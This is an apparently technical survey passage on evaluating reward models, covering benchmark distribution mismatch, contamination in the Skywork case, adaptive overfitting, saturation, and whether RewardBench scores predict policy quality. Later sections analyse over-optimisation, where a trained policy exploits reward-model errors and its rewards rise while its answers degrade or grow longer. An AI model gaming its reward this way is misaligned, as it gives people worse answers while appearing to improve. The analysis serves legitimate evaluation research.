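Freezing a dataset does not in itself cause any of these gaps. Suppose a developer draws 2,000 prompts at random from actual use, keeps them out of all training data, has the current policy write two responses to each, and asks a representative group of users to label the pairs. The developer then freezes the dataset. For any reward model built without knowledge of those cases, the expected score equals its accuracy on the target distribution, apart from errors in the labels. In the formula above, w_k equals v_k and a_k equals b_k for every type, so both sums are zero.

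Such a dataset measures generalisation in the sense that matters to this developer, but it goes out of date as users ask for other things and the policy learns to write differently. After a few months, the old sample no longer matches the current prompts and responses. How quickly this happens depends on the product. The same test could remain suitable for a long time if the reward model is used for best-of-n selection with an unchanged policy, but if it is used to train a policy, the test may need new responses after every round.

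Luo and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if it means that fixed datasets can't measure generalisation at all, because much of the evidence against relying on a single score comes from other fixed datasets, including RMGAP and RMB. The argument does show that a developer can't treat a reward model's score on a dataset as its accuracy in use without knowing how the dataset's distribution compares with the distribution in use.

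Changing the test cases doesn't remove this requirement. Luo and colleagues choose new cases for every pair of reward models, but always from a pool of rewritten prompts from six public tests. If users' requests look nothing like those prompts, choosing different cases from the pool won't fix the mismatch. The researchers say their coverage of specialised and fast-changing subjects is limited.

The prompts in RewardBench 2 are new and most come from real users, so they are closer to what a chatbot receives, but the mix is artificial. Malik and colleagues selected the prompts with classifiers for quality and topic, then cut about 3,000 candidates down to 1,865 by hand. The Ties prompts make up 5% of the dataset but 17% of the score, because the six areas count equally. It's hard to imagine a chatbot for which one request in six is of this kind.

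A dataset can also keep the natural mix of prompts. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and 20 leading language models wrote the responses. The site's visitors asked their own questions and chose the answers they liked, though they aren't typical of every product's users.

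Reward models are harder to tell apart on the more realistic Chatbot Arena pairs. Malik and colleagues tested 14 reasonably good reward models, whose scores ranged from 76% to 89% on the original RewardBench but only from 60% to 64% on the Chatbot Arena pairs. Disagreement between visitors probably explains much of this. The size of the dataset partly compensates. By simple arithmetic, if two reward models disagree on 20% of the pairs, 16,038 pairs are enough to detect a true difference of about one point.

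### How much of the 20-point fall is due to new prompts

Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Most of the fall seems to have a simpler cause than poor generalisation to RewardBench 2's new prompts.

On RewardBench, a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, and on RewardBench 2 it usually has to pick the best of four. The second task is harder even when the prompts and the quality of the responses are the same. Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled one reward model by training it on reversed labels, and it scored 54% on RewardBench and 22% on RewardBench 2. Both scores are close to what guessing would produce, so the 32-point drop does not show a loss of ability.

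RMB provides another estimate of the effect of format, because it includes both pairs and longer lists for the same kinds of prompts, with responses from the same models and ratings from the same judge. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of pairs and found the best response in 63.9% of lists. Across the 18 models with both results, accuracy was on average about 18 percentage points lower on lists than on pairs (calculated from Zhou and colleagues' scores). This is an imperfect measure of the effect of format, because the lists contain at least three responses and the pairs may not be as hard as the lists.

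We can also estimate the effect for RewardBench 2. Suppose a reward model's scores for correct and wrong responses follow two normal curves of the same width. If the curves are far enough apart to give a pairwise accuracy of 83%, the reward model will pick the one correct response out of four about 66% of the time. The 14 reasonably good reward models averaged 82.9% on RewardBench and 63.8% on RewardBench 2. By this estimate, the format accounts for about 17 of the 19 points they lost. The true figure is probably a few points lower, because the calculation uses overall averages and the sections of RewardBench differ a lot in difficulty.

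That leaves between two and perhaps six points for everything else, including harder tasks and new prompts. The task clearly matters, since Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instructions, although both use new prompts from real users. It scores 96.7% on Safety, where the prompts come from a public dataset. If new prompts were the main difficulty, the model should score lower on Focus than on Safety.

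The new prompts didn't change the order of Malik and colleagues' own reward models much either. Across the 17 they tested on both datasets, the correlation between the scores was 0.97. Three deliberately bad reward models inflate that figure, but it's still about 0.90 without them (calculated here). The two datasets agreed less about reward models from other developers, which Malik and colleagues consider a possible sign that some of those developers had fitted their models to the original RewardBench.

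The comparison can't measure how well reward models handle new prompts, because the format, the tasks and the prompts all changed at once. A proper test would need old and new prompts of similar difficulty, in the same format, and reward models whose training data the researchers knew.

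## What repeated use does to a fixed test set

The best scores on RewardBench rose from about 90% in 2024 to nearly 98% in 2025. Reward models improved over that time, but scores on a widely reused test can also be misleading in three ways.

Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close copies of them, in training data. A contaminated reward model does better on cases it has seen than on new cases of the same kind and difficulty. Selection by test score happens when developers try many models or settings and keep whichever scores highest. This can inflate a score even if no test case enters the training data. The winner's score then drops on a fresh sample from the same source, and it tends to drop further if the developer tried more versions. Saturation happens when the best models score so close to each other and to the highest attainable score that the test can't reliably rank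 them. A saturated test may still give accurate scores, but the gaps between the leading models are smaller than the margin of error.

### The Skywork case

Contamination is often accidental. Lambert explains that developers collect training text from websites that list test questions, and that users paste such questions into chatbots whose logs later become training data. *RewardBench* (2024) lists as a limitation that some models may have been trained directly on AlpacaEval or MT Bench, two of its sources of prompts.

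In October 2024, two reward models from Skywork AI ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes training both on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets. About a third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, whose creators gave the language model Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation, so that it wrote the user's question as well as the answers. Another reward model scored the answers, and its scores determined the preference labels.

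While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 Magpie Ultra prompts might overlap with the RewardBench test set. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B had trained on those prompts and reproduced them, but nobody has confirmed the cause. Some RewardBench prompts also come from older datasets that many developers train on, so a prompt can end up in both the training data and the test set without anyone copying the test.

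The RewardBench team's script searches for runs of consecutive words or tokens (pieces of words) that appear in both a training prompt and a test prompt. The table shows the number of matches longer than seven words or tokens.

| Training dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
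| Skywork, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |

These are counts of possible copies. "What is the best way to learn how to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn how to code?" share nine words in a row but are different questions. However, the script would miss a thorough paraphrase of a test prompt.

Skywork's data was not unusual. Preference 700K has almost three times as many matching prompts, and developers have used it and Nectar to train many of the open reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard. If most of the leading models trained on the same overlapping prompts, contamination could raise all their scores without changing their ranking much.

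Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both reward models on the remaining 77,000 pairs with the same settings.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

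Both overall scores rose after the overlap was removed, which suggests that it had not inflated them. One likely reason is that the reward models had seen some of the test's prompts but not its response pairs. Their training data paired those prompts with different answers, labelled by another reward model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's.

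The rise may be due to chance. If the original and cleaned versions gave different results on 5% of the pairs in each section, the standard error of the change would be about half a point (calculated here), which is as large as the changes. An inflation of a few tenths of a point could therefore have gone unnoticed. The cleaning was also incomplete, since 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the training data. Liu and colleagues also tested removing every matching prompt, and the scores were practically the same.

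RewardBench 2 offers another check because most of its prompts are new. The original models' lead over the cleaned versions was larger on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, whereas it should have been smaller if contamination had inflated the original models' RewardBench scores. The original 27B model scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2 and the cleaned one 75.3, according to Malik and colleagues. The original 8B model scored 73.1, and Liu and colleagues give 71.8 for the cleaned one in their 2025 paper. These gaps are small too, but they also show no sign of inflation.

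The Skywork case therefore shows that thousands of overlapping prompts need not raise a score noticeably. It doesn't show that contamination is harmless in general, because a reward model trained on RewardBench's own response pairs and labels could memorise the answers. Removing the pairs with overlapping prompts also changed the mix of training data, so a better experiment would include a control that removed an equal number of Magpie Ultra pairs with no match in RewardBench.

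### The best of many tries

In the Skywork paper, Liu and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among eight loss functions, the best four of which scored between 93.4 and 93.8. They later filtered their data further and reached 96.8 with the 27B model, but didn't release that version. They wrote that it was unclear whether the high score came from overfitting or from a better reward model.

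Suppose a developer trains 100 reward models that are all 80% accurate and tests them on the same 500 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 84.5%. On a fresh set of cases, the model with that score would score about 80%. This effect is called adaptive overfitting, because the developer's choices adapt to the cases in the test.

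The table shows the average inflation of the best score, in percentage points, for other numbers of models and cases (calculated the same way).

| Equally good models tried | 500 cases | 2,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of tries and halves when the number of cases quadruples. It is also smaller when the models make similar mistakes, as versions of one reward model usually do. If each pair of the 100 models disagrees on 15% of the cases, rather than the 32% expected from independent errors, the inflation on 500 cases is about 3.1 points instead of 4.5.

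Selection can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. If another developer tests an 82% accurate model once, it will usually score lower than the 80% accurate model that was picked as the best of 100.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt two image tests

By this reasoning, models should be badly overfitted to the most popular tests in machine learning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000. They then tested a wide range of older and newer classifiers on both.

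Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the classifiers barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first. On ImageNet, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th.

Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, so the fall shrank as classifiers improved. If adaptive overfitting had caused the fall, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, since their developers had the most opportunity to tune them to the old test.

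Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they built the new ImageNet set, several workers looked at each candidate image and selected those that belonged to a given category. In the main version of the new set, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, and accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test. In a version built from the images that workers selected most often, the average was 93% and accuracy was two points higher than on the original. The choice of images changed accuracy by 14 points, even though the labels were correct in both versions. A rebuilt preference dataset could produce lower scores just because its response pairs were closer in quality.

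As Recht and colleagues point out, the experiment can't rule out that adaptation to the old test inflated all the scores by about the same amount. ImageNet's original test set has 50,000 images, while the Chat section of RewardBench has only 358 pairs, so selection could inflate scores much more there.

### Order and level

If two reward models' scores fall equally on a fresh test, the developer should still choose the same one, though the scores themselves matter for deciding whether either is good enough to use. Recht and colleagues' result is therefore more encouraging for choosing a model than for predicting its accuracy. But the ranking is less reliable when models' scores are close. The two leading ImageNet models in their summary scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

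Nobody seems to have rebuilt a preference dataset in this way. RewardBench 2 comes closest, but its format and tasks are different too.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer tests rose, fell or stayed about the same. For example, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0 on RewardBench, and one of Liu and colleagues' own models, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scores 85.2. Yet on six newer tests the small model averages 68.6 and the large one 67.0 (calculated from their scores).

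Overfitting to RewardBench would produce this pattern, which differs from the one for images. But the newer tests also measure other things, so the comparison can't show how much of the mismatch comes from overfitting. Liu and colleagues add that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or have very similar training data. A new model near the top may therefore be a small variation on an existing one.

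### When a test runs out of errors

Parts of RewardBench have too few errors left to separate good models. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a simple judge based on GPT-4o scored above 97% on every coding subset. Each subset has 164 pairs, so the judge made at most five mistakes. Even a perfect judge could do better on only those five pairs. Five fair coin flips all land the same way about 6% of the time, so the difference would fall short of 95% confidence.

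Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 tests of language models. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which gives a ratio R, and calculate

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the leading models are practically tied. The index is 0.78 if the gap between them is half a standard error and 0.37 if it's one standard error. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high. That share was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated.

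The index probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers replace the number of cases with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating the results. A test with 2,500 cases then counts as if it had 50, which makes its standard error about seven times too large. So some of the 29 tests could still separate the best model from the fifth-best in an ordinary comparison, especially one that uses the same cases for both models.

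### Ways to renew a test

Developers can limit selection effects without new data by choosing settings on one set of cases and reporting the score on another. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, set aside 1,000 cases for each of their six tasks to choose the learning rate. In the example of the 100 reward models, the winner would score about 80%, its true accuracy, on a second set of 500 cases. This works only while the second set plays no part in the choice. If developers try new versions because the second score was disappointing, they begin to overfit to that set as well.

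A private test set prevents accidental contamination as long as nobody leaks it. But developers can still submit many versions and keep the best, so the owner has to limit submissions or report scores less precisely. Outsiders also can't check the labels for mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private tests, but only four of the 60 tests they studied were private. Saturation is also a poor measure of whether keeping a test private works, because models can saturate a private test by becoming more capable.

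Prompts with known dates offer protection if people wrote them after the reward model's training data was collected. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies a looser version of this rule, using only tests released no more than a month before its base model. But a newly released test can contain older prompts. Malik and colleagues note that RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench all reuse prompts from RewardBench. The preference data used to train the base model into a reward model may also be more recent than the test. Even prompts that are new to this year's reward models may be in the training data for next year's.

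Regularly replacing some or all of the cases deals with both contamination and selection, and the new cases can be harder if the old ones have become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues recommend such updates, along with rules for when to retire a test. But scores from different editions aren't comparable, because a small change in how people select cases can move accuracy by more than ten points, as the ImageNet experiment shows. The organisers therefore have to run older reward models on each new edition, which is cheap for open models but impossible for withdrawn commercial ones. They also have to pay for new labels each time.

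Automatic rewriting is cheaper because a language model can produce thousands of new versions of existing prompts. Luo and colleagues used this method for their own test cases. Rewriting can also help detect contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions. Lambert describes how researchers check for this with altered versions of tests such as MATH, a set of maths problems. They suspect contamination if a model does much worse than its rivals on the altered questions.

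Rewriting a test prompt may leave too much of it unchanged. A reward model trained on a maths problem may still benefit from that training when the problem is reworded, even though a script that searches for matching runs of words no longer detects the overlap. Changing more of the prompt reduces this risk but may also change which response is better. If the rewrite adds a request for a brief answer, the old preference label may be wrong, so someone has to judge the pair again.

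## Whether scores on fixed datasets predict results in use

A score on a fixed dataset is useful if reward models with higher scores lead to better responses. To check this, researchers record the scores of several reward models, use each model for best-of-n selection or to train a copy of the same policy, and measure the quality of the responses. They calculate the correlation between the scores and response quality. A correlation of 1 means that quality rises exactly in line with the scores, 0 means there is no such relation, and a negative value means that higher scores go with worse responses.

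*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper on whether scores on fixed datasets predict results in use, and later studies cite it for the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. Frick and colleagues and Malik and colleagues tested whether scores predict results for general-purpose chatbots. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for knowledge of different cultures, and *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) for individual users' preferences. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examined which of a reward model's mistakes matter.

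| Study | Reward models | Policy | Use | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Average of seven tests | 0.87 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Best-of-16 | Model judge | 0.26 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Direct preference optimisation | 12,190 human votes | Up to 0.80 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reinforcement learning | Average of nine tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without three bad models (calculated here) |
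| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reinforcement learning | Three tests of cultural knowledge | Above 0.77 for one dataset, within 0.32 of zero for another |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | Average of eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | Model judge | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | Scores from another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

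Some of these figures compare the scores themselves and others only the rankings, so small differences between rows mean little. The number of reward models matters more. With 113 of them, the 95% interval around 0.87 runs from about 0.82 to 0.91. With nine, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with anything from 0.29 to 0.96, and with six, 0.37 is compatible with anything from −0.63 to 0.91. (These intervals are calculated here and treat the reward models as independent, which is generous, because many share a base model or training data.)

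Ma and colleagues describe their dataset's correlation with downstream quality as strong, but six reward models are too few to support that claim. Although they show that each model's accuracy is precise to within about three points, because each figure comes from at least 767 pairs, this precision doesn't make up for the small number of models.

### Best-of-n selection

The evidence that scores predict results is best for reward models used to pick one of several responses. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 responses to each prompt in tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Each reward model picked one response per prompt, and the researchers marked the picks as if they were the language model's only answers. Scores in the Factuality area of RewardBench 2 had the highest correlation with the results. Scores in the maths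 area predicted results in maths and coding well, while those in the Focus and Ties areas were less predictive.

A strong correlation makes sense because picking the best of 16 responses is much like picking the best of four, which is the task in most of RewardBench 2.

The figure of 0.87 may be lower in other settings. The researchers first tried stronger language models as the source of responses, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. They chose a weaker language model because its responses varied more. The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of scores, and it's easier to predict that a good reward model will beat a bad one than which of two good ones will win. Most of the seven tests have known answers, so the result provides little evidence about matters of taste.

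### Training on responses the reward model has picked

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine reward models to select preferred responses, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and their votes produced a rating for each.

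The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, was rated 1216, and the worst was rated 1172. On Chatbot Arena's scale, that gap means the best would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst. Before this training, the Llama model was rated 1178. Training with five of the reward models raised its rating, and training with the other four lowered it slightly, within the margin of error. Those four include the two Skywork models that ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024.

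Accuracy on individual human preference pairs was the best predictor. On the hard prompts, its correlation with the ratings was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for average accuracy on tasks with known answers (both calculated from the published scores). A reward model's accuracy in reproducing the overall ranking of 20 chatbots was almost no help in predicting the ratings. On the hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots best of the nine reward models, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, at 57%, and its policy was among the worst.

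The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. That explanation is plausible, but 0.80 is the best result from many combinations of measures and categories, tested on only nine reward models, so it probably overstates the correlation.

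Lai and colleagues object that the method uses fixed training data. Each reward model finished scoring before training began, so the policy could not respond to its scores with new kinds of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it does so throughout training.

### Reinforcement learning and the choice of base model

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their own reward models. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on the nine tests.

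| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base family as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but bad on purpose | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

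The dataset scores correctly identified the bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, however, the scores differed by almost 19 points, while the trained policies differed by only 1.2. The lowest-scoring of these reward models produced a better policy than the highest-scoring one. The policy results come from the best point in each training run, so a policy that improved and later got worse would still score well.

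The three reward models with the highest scores produced some of the worst policies. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy belonged to the Tulu family. This is why the correlation changes from 0.72 to −0.72 when these models are left out. Changing the strength of the penalty for departing from the original policy didn't eliminate the gap between scores and results, and scores on other datasets, including the original RewardBench, also predicted the results poorly.

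It's unclear why a different base model hurt results so much. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at picking from the same policy's responses in the best-of-16 test, so they could evidently judge its writing before training, and the problem appeared only once training had begun. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of using the finished model.

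### The same reward models on two datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared two datasets as predictors for the same reward models and policies: M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, and their own CARB. CARB has 8,576 prompts on ten cultures and covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. Many of its wrong answers come from language models that were given information about the wrong culture.

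The researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and tested it on questions about different cultures. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%. In a separate best-of-16 experiment with 20 reward models, CARB again predicted the results well and M-RewardBench poorly.

A translated question about Python code tests a reward model's ability to process Korean, but not its knowledge of Korean customs. A dataset can therefore fail to predict results because it covers the wrong things, and a more relevant one can succeed. The size of CARB's advantage is less certain. GPT-4o helped write the prompts in CARB and also graded two of the three outcome tests, so its cultural biases may have influenced both. The 17 reward models also had different base models, and it's unclear why this didn't undermine the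 prediction as it did for Malik and colleagues.

### Similar scores and different policies

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out an assessment of two responses and then name the better one. The models had nearly the same accuracy on three datasets. The researchers used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with the same settings, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general chat, science, coding and following instructions, but the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

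To explain this, the researchers looked at the written assessments. In their example, someone has frozen during a presentation and wants comfort. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points. The last two columns show the share of correct choices that had an unsound reason.

| Dataset | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B unsound | RRM-32B unsound |
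|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Frick and colleagues' human preference pairs | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Across all the reward models used for training, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results. A stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if the reason for it is also sound, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

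Most of that difference seems to come from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, ordinary accuracy correlates with results at 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the dataset, and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92 (calculated from the published averages). So accuracy predicted results fairly well for those six, but it didn't predict that RRM-32B would fail badly. The stricter score also has limits. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them. Two of the six reward models had training designed to pass this kind of check. And the score can't be applied to ordinary reward models, which return a number without a reason.

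Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained a policy with reward models ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They found RewardBench useful overall, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy. They suspect that differences between scores above 90 mean little, and that how easily the policy can exploit a reward model matters more. The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, and beat the smallest by about three points on a maths competition. In coding, the choice of reward model changed results by less than one point.

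### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

When the policy was trained with RRM-32B, its rewards rose while its answers got worse. This is over-optimisation, in which training leads the policy to give more of the answers that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) examines this effect.

Suppose a reward model ranks a policy's responses perfectly, except for one bad kind that makes up 2% of them. These responses are worse than all the others, but the reward model scores them five points higher. About 3.9% of random pairs of the policy's responses contain exactly one bad response, so the reward model's accuracy is about 96%. In best-of-16 selection, the user gets a bad response whenever at least one of the 16 is bad, which happens for about 28% of prompts. In reinforcement learning, the formula for the ideal policy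 multiplies the probability of each bad response by exp(5/β) relative to the rest. Bad responses therefore grow from 2% of the total to about 75% with β at 1, and to more than 99% with β at 0.5.

The same flaw therefore lowers accuracy by four points and may ruin a policy, depending on how strongly training optimizes for the reward model's scores. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from correct scores.

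Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their smallest reward model. The policy earned higher scores mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. Changing how they averaged the training loss and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The 950-step run scored two points higher on ArenaHard than a 550-step run, but almost one point lower after correction for style. These are small differences between single runs, but they fit the suspicion that some of the later progress was only in style.

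### Mistakes that do little harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues show that some mistakes hardly affect training and some even help. In the simplest version of their analysis, where making one response more likely doesn't directly favour any other, training pushes each response up or down by

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its score, and V is the average score of the policy's responses. Training lowers the probability of a response that scores below average, so it usually doesn't matter whether its score is slightly too low or much too low. Errors in the scores of very improbable responses don't matter much either, because π(y) is close to zero.

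Suppose a prompt has one excellent response with a true value of 1 and a probability of 1%, and a mediocre one with a value of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. All other responses are bad, with a value of −1. If a reward model scores everything correctly, the average score is −0.62. Training pushes each response by its probability times the difference between its score and the average. This is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the excellent response and 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one, which is about 17 times as strong. As the policy favours the mediocre response more and more, the excellent one can become so rare that learning almost stops.

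If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average drops to −0.98, the push on the excellent response is about 0.02, and the mediocre response is pushed down slightly. The policy then moves directly towards the best response because of an error that would lower the reward model's accuracy. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact calculation of each update.

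A related experiment suggests that this can happen in real training. Researchers asked a small language model to meet two conditions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one condition was much easier at first, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both conditions could teach it both. When the conditions were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work well.

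Shang and colleagues then adjusted pairwise accuracy to ignore mistakes that are probably harmless. A reward model gets credit for a pair if

score of the other response < the larger of (score of the preferred response, V)

If V is 1.0 and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the other 0.6, the model ranks them wrongly but still gets credit, because training would discourage both. If the scores are 1.2 and 1.8, it gets no credit. The measure depends on the policy, so the developer has to sample some of the policy's responses to estimate V. This takes little compute compared with a training run.

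To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, provided both the preference labels and the final measure of quality in place of people. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but no version had a correlation above 0.4 in the main experiments.

Poor coverage of prompts or unrepresentative labels can't easily explain such weak correlations. The researchers measured accuracy on the prompts they used for training, and the labels came from the same source as the final measure of quality. The responses in the labelled pairs didn't come from the policies, but giving more weight to responses a policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the prediction. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the trained policies instead of ArmoRM. However, all the policies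 were small, and both judges were models rather than people.

### Gaps between scores

A policy can also learn at different speeds from reward models that rank responses identically. According to a summary by Shang and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores.

In the earlier example of two equally probable responses, a lead of 1.5 points raised the probability of the better one to 82% in the ideal policy. A lead of 0.15 points counts the same for accuracy, but with the same penalty it raises that probability to just 54%, and its initial push on the policy is only a tenth as strong.

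A developer can easily correct gaps between scores that are all too small by the same factor. It is harder to correct a reward model that scores a strong chatbot's answer far above a weak one's but gives nearly equal scores to two answers from the same policy. A dataset of easy comparisons would not reveal this problem. Some training methods, including the reward shaping that Wang and colleagues use, divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. This restores the size of the gaps, but it probably also magnifies random errors when the responses are equally good. Only the Ties area of RewardBench 2 takes the size of gaps into account.

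### What better coverage would fix

A more relevant dataset would solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues found with M-RewardBench. Labelling newer responses would also reveal some over-optimisation. Suppose training raises the share of bad responses in the example from 2% to 30%. About 42% of random pairs then contain exactly one bad response, and the reward model's accuracy on new pairs falls from 96% to about 58%. A developer who collects labels during training would notice the drop, but the score on the original dataset would stay the same.

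Other failures would remain even if the dataset matched the target distribution. In best-of-16 selection the policy doesn't change, so pairs drawn from its responses are fully representative, yet a reward model with 96% accuracy can still give a bad result for 28% of prompts. Pairwise accuracy also gives the same weight to a harmless mistake as to one that stalls training, and to a large gap as to a small one. Fresh human labels won't fix these problems if the experimenter still only counts correct rankings.

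For best-of-n selection, a developer can measure results in use directly by having people rate the responses that each reward model picks. For reinforcement learning, dataset scores are useful for rejecting clearly bad reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer would have to train a policy with each one and have people compare the policies' responses, which is too expensive to do for more than a few reward models.

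## Choosing test cases on which reward models disagree

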